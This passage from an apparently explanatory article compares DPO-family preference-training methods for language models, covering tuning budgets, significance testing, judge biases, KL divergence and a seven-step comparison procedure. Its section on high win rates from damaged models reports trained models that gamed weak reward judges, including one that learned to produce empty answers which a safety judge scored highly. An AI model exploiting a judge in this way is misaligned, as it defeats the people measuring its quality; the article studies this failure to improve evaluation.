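Many of the advantages claimed in earlier papers disappeared once every method was tuned. On the Reddit task, win rates ranged from 87.2% for ASFT to 92.6% for APO-Zero, compared with 35.6% for the SFT model. With 500 test posts, a win rate near 91% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the order of the top seven methods is unreliable. Results for the 3B chat models also overlapped.

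Among the 8B chat models, every pairwise method scored higher on ArenaHard than every pointwise method. The pairwise methods won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons, and the pointwise methods won 13.5% to 17.3%. Eight methods can be split into two groups of four in 70 ways, so if the type of loss made no difference, the pairwise methods would take the top four places with a probability of 1/70, or 0.014. The same split appeared with Mistral 7B. Tuning budgets weren't quite equal, but they favoured the pointwise methods. The published grids for the 8B models contain 24 to 36 settings for each pointwise method and 7 to 24 for each pairwise one.

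A cleaner test uses the same score in both kinds of loss. With the score from AlphaPO, another relative of DPO, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 31.6% on six mathematics benchmarks after pairwise training and 29.2% after pointwise training. The 7B model averaged 29.5% and 29.2%, so the advantage of pairwise training again depended on the model. These benchmarks have fixed answers, so a judge's preferences can't explain the difference.

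### Why pairwise losses may do better

Suppose a model scores the chosen answer at 3 and the rejected one at 1, with beta at 1. If training lowers both scores by 2, the gap stays the same and so does a pairwise loss, at 0.13. ASFT's pointwise loss more than halves:

$$-\log\sigma(3)-\log\sigma(-1)=1.36\quad\longrightarrow\quad-\log\sigma(1)-\log\sigma(1)=0.63$$

Pointwise training therefore rewards changes that leave the ranking untouched. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that these changes use up capacity the model needs for harder pairs. On easy tasks the model has capacity to spare, and on very hard ones neither type of loss helps much, so the two should differ mainly on tasks of medium difficulty. They tested the idea on simulated data with tiny networks. For the language models, they infer each task's difficulty from the dataset and the model's size, so the explanation is still tentative.

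### Twenty versions of DPO without separate tuning

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 versions of DPO, including the original, using the same code, data and optimiser for each. Each version trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on preference pairs that the model had generated from GSM8K's training problems. Li ran five seeds per version and measured exact-match accuracy on the 1,319 test problems.

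The original DPO averaged 49.8%, and 14 of the 19 alternatives came within three points of it. ORPO did best at 53.9%, and SimPO did worst at 38.2%.

Testing 19 alternatives against DPO at the 5% level would give about a 62% chance of at least one false positive if the tests were independent and no alternative really differed from DPO. Li therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, dividing the 5% threshold by 19 to get 0.0026. ORPO's p-value of 0.013 was above this threshold. Only SimPO differed significantly from DPO, and it was 11.5 points worse.

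Li concludes that the choice of loss changes scores by about one point and says that five seeds are enough to detect such a difference. The results contradict the claim about seeds, since even ORPO's 4.1-point lead failed the test. A version whose scores varied between seeds as much as DPO's would need a lead of about 6 points to pass. The experiment makes very large improvements unlikely, but a four-point gain could easily be real.

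SimPO's poor score may reflect its settings more than its loss. Li used a beta of 0.1 and a target margin of 0.5. To reach that target, the chosen answer would have to lead by 5 nats per token, making its average token about 150 times as likely as the rejected answer's. The SimPO paper recommends a beta of 2.0 to 2.5, and Gorbatovski and colleagues got their best SimPO results with betas from 0.5 to 20. Li argues that running methods without tuning each one reflects how people use them. Untuned runs are a reasonable test of default settings, but they can't show which loss is best.

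### A ranking that changed with model size and scoring rule

Li also compared several methods across model sizes. The strict scores below count an answer only if it is in a set format, while flexible scoring accepts the number anywhere in the text.

| Method | 1.5B, strict | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.4% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| IPO | 52.2% | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 80.2% | 82.5% |
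| DPO | 49.1% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

Under strict scoring, SimPO went from last at 1.5B to first at 7B, and SFT went from first to last. The rank correlation between the two sizes is −0.9. Li trained the 7B models with LoRA and the 1.5B models in full, but the two training methods gave similar results at 3B, so LoRA is unlikely to have caused the reversal.

Flexible scoring weakens the reversal considerably. SimPO falls to fourth at 7B and DPO ranks first, while the order at 1.5B stays the same, so the correlation between the rankings at the two sizes is only −0.3. Li acknowledges that the change with size partly reflects how reliably each method taught the answer format.

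At the 3B scale, whether SFT helped depended on the scoring rule. SFT raised strict accuracy from 10.7% to 18.0% but lowered flexible accuracy from 62.9% to 44.3%.

A token-level version of GRPO scored highest at 1.5B, with 58.0%, but Li didn't run it at 3B or 7B. Two other versions of GRPO scored 39.6% and 5.2%, so the details of a loss can greatly affect results in reinforcement learning.

Differences on GSM8K didn't carry over to other tests. On MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems, five of the 1.5B models scored within 0.54 points of one another. The standard error of each score is about 0.6 points, so their ranking is mostly noise.

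### Biases and agreement of model judges

*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* cites earlier work showing that model judges can favour longer answers, answers in a particular position and their own writing. A judge may also favour headings, lists or a confident tone.

Length-controlled win rates correct for the judge's bias toward longer answers. The method fits a statistical model of how the judge's choices depend on the difference in length, then estimates the win rate for answers of equal length. Suppose two models write equally good answers, but one model's answers are longer, and the extra length raises its log-odds of winning by 0.6. That model wins 65% of the raw comparisons and 50% after the correction.

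Length control can change which method looks better. In the 8B runs with a separate SFT stage, ORPO scored 24.1% to DPO's 23.4% with length control, but 17.8% to DPO's 20.0% without it. Length control can also overcorrect, because some answers are longer for a good reason, and it doesn't remove preferences for other features of style.

Position bias is easier to handle, because the judge can compare each pair in both orders. In the DPO study, the Arena-Hard judge did this, while the MT-Bench judge always saw the new model's answer first. A fixed order may inflate every win rate, but it distorts the ranking less because it affects all the models similarly.

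The DPO study had Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B score the same answers to test how much the choice of judge mattered. Their rankings of nine combinations of learning rate and beta agreed closely for models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, with correlations of 0.90, 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95. At 0.6 billion parameters the correlation was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from zero with only nine settings. The smallest models' answers may have been too similar in quality for the judges to tell apart. A developer who tunes on a very small model to save money could therefore choose settings that reflect the judge's biases rather than the quality of the answers.

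High agreement makes it unlikely that one judge's peculiarities produced the ranking. However, two judges that both favour long answers would agree as well.

### High win rates from damaged models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that win rate can rise while general ability falls. The researchers trained small models with online DPO, using a judge model to label the pairs. They measured win rate against the SFT model with the same judge, and general ability by average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks.

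Choosing a model by win rate alone can mean picking one that has lost accuracy. The clearest case is Qwen3-1.7B, trained to avoid harmful answers. With a weak judge, a small reward model based on DeBERTa, it beat the SFT model 97.9% of the time, but its benchmark accuracy fell by 5.3 points. With Skywork, a stronger reward model, it won 60.9% of the time and its accuracy rose by 1.2 points. With GPT-5-mini, it won 85.1% of the time and its accuracy rose by 0.5 points.

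Llama-3.2-3B lost even more accuracy with the weak judge, 11.5 points on average, but this result is harder to interpret. Its win rate had a standard deviation of 39 points across three seeds, which is consistent with one failed run that the judge also rated badly. On helpfulness prompts, however, also with the weak judge, the same model won 96.1% of comparisons and its accuracy rose by 2.2 points.

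In a run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, a reward model for safety, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to none. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, yet the win rate was above 70%. Beaver may have given empty answers higher scores because they can't cause harm.

These failures came mostly from weak or narrow judges, so they don't discredit win rate in general. A capable judge that hadn't labelled the training data would probably have caught the empty answers. Benchmarks can miss this kind of failure too. Many only compare the probabilities of given options, so a model that no longer writes anything could still score well. A capability check should therefore include tasks that require written answers.

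### Quality at the same KL divergence

Comparing methods at one beta each can also mislead because they may move different distances from the reference model. Suppose method A wins 56%, 63% and 66% of comparisons at KL divergences of 5, 15 and 40 nats, and method B wins 59%, 62% and 55%. B does better than A at 5 nats but worse at 40, so publishing one run of each would hide that the ranking depends on KL divergence.

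Gorbatovski and colleagues trained each method with several values of beta and plotted win rate against KL divergence. For the 8B models, pairwise methods reached higher win rates, although the confidence intervals overlapped. The plots also show which method improves quality most for a given amount of change from the SFT model. This matters to a developer who wants to preserve that model's other skills.

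KL divergence is an imperfect way to compare alignment methods. It adds up over tokens, so a model that writes longer answers can have a higher value with the same change per token. ORPO and ASFT have no explicit tie to the reference model, so even a high beta doesn't bring their divergence from it close to zero.

### A comparison procedure and its costs

1. Start every method from the same SFT model and train on the same pairs. Otherwise, a better starting point can look like a better method. The ranking may still depend on that starting point: when Gorbatovski and colleagues gave the SFT stage only 3% of its usual data, ASFT beat ORPO and SimPO. Sharing one SFT model saves money, and 10% of the data was enough to reach at least 95% of full-data performance. Repeating the comparison on a second dataset roughly doubles the cost but shows whether the ranking holds.

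2. Give every method the same number of settings, over a range that suits its own beta. In the DPO study, DPO's gain over the SFT model at 4B was 176 Elo points, well below the 295 between its best and worst settings, so poor tuning can easily outweigh a real difference between methods. The number of settings matters because picking the highest of several noisy scores inflates the result, by about 1.4 standard deviations with 7 equally good settings and 1.9 with 24.

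This tuning step takes the most compute. The 8B runs by Gorbatovski and colleagues took 24 to 48 GPU-hours each, so testing 24 settings would take 24 to 48 GPU-days per method. Their whole study used about 651 GPU-days. Tuning on a smaller model is risky, because in the DPO study the settings chosen at 1.7B were the worst of the nine shared settings at 4B. Stopping the weakest three-quarters of runs after 30% of training would save about half the computation, but it could discard a run that would have improved later.

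3. Repeat the best setting of each method with several seeds. Two of Li's 3B DPO runs differed only in their seed and scored 16.5% and 12.4%, a gap that could easily pass for a difference between methods. Two extra runs on top of 24 add about 8% to the training cost. The developer should also check that the seed has an effect. A bug in Li's software had fixed the order of the data, and after the repair SimPO's accuracy at 1.5B fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%.

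4. Choose checkpoints and settings by judging generated answers, then report results on new prompts. This avoids both the poor choices that held-out loss can make and the inflated scores of lucky runs. At 14B, the DPO study spent about 165 GPU-hours per setting on training and 36 on evaluation, including intermediate checkpoints and both judges.

5. Plot quality against KL divergence for all the betas, so that a method gets no credit merely for having moved further. The tuning runs already supply the models. The extra work is to sample answers and compute their log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model.

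6. Use at least two judges from different model families, keep both out of the training labels, and add capability tests. This guards against one judge's biases and against damage that no judge looks for. Judging both orders with two judges takes four times as many calls as one judge and one order. When the judges disagree, people should read a sample of the answers before anyone makes an important decision.

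7. Publish the training curves as diagnostics and leave them out of the ranking. They cost nothing extra, but using them to reject models could be a mistake. In Li's comparison, the loss of one DPO variant, SPPO, diverged to 84, and Cal-DPO's ended between 10 and 45, yet both models solved more problems than the original DPO's 49.8%, with 52.6% and 52.2%.

The same logs do help find faults. In twelve of Li's 20 versions, all five seeds ended with exactly the same loss, which suggests that the seed had no effect on training. If so, the five models in each of those versions should also get identical scores, because in this test they always wrote the most likely token. But Li reports a spread in accuracy for every version, so someone should check those figures before relying on the significance tests.
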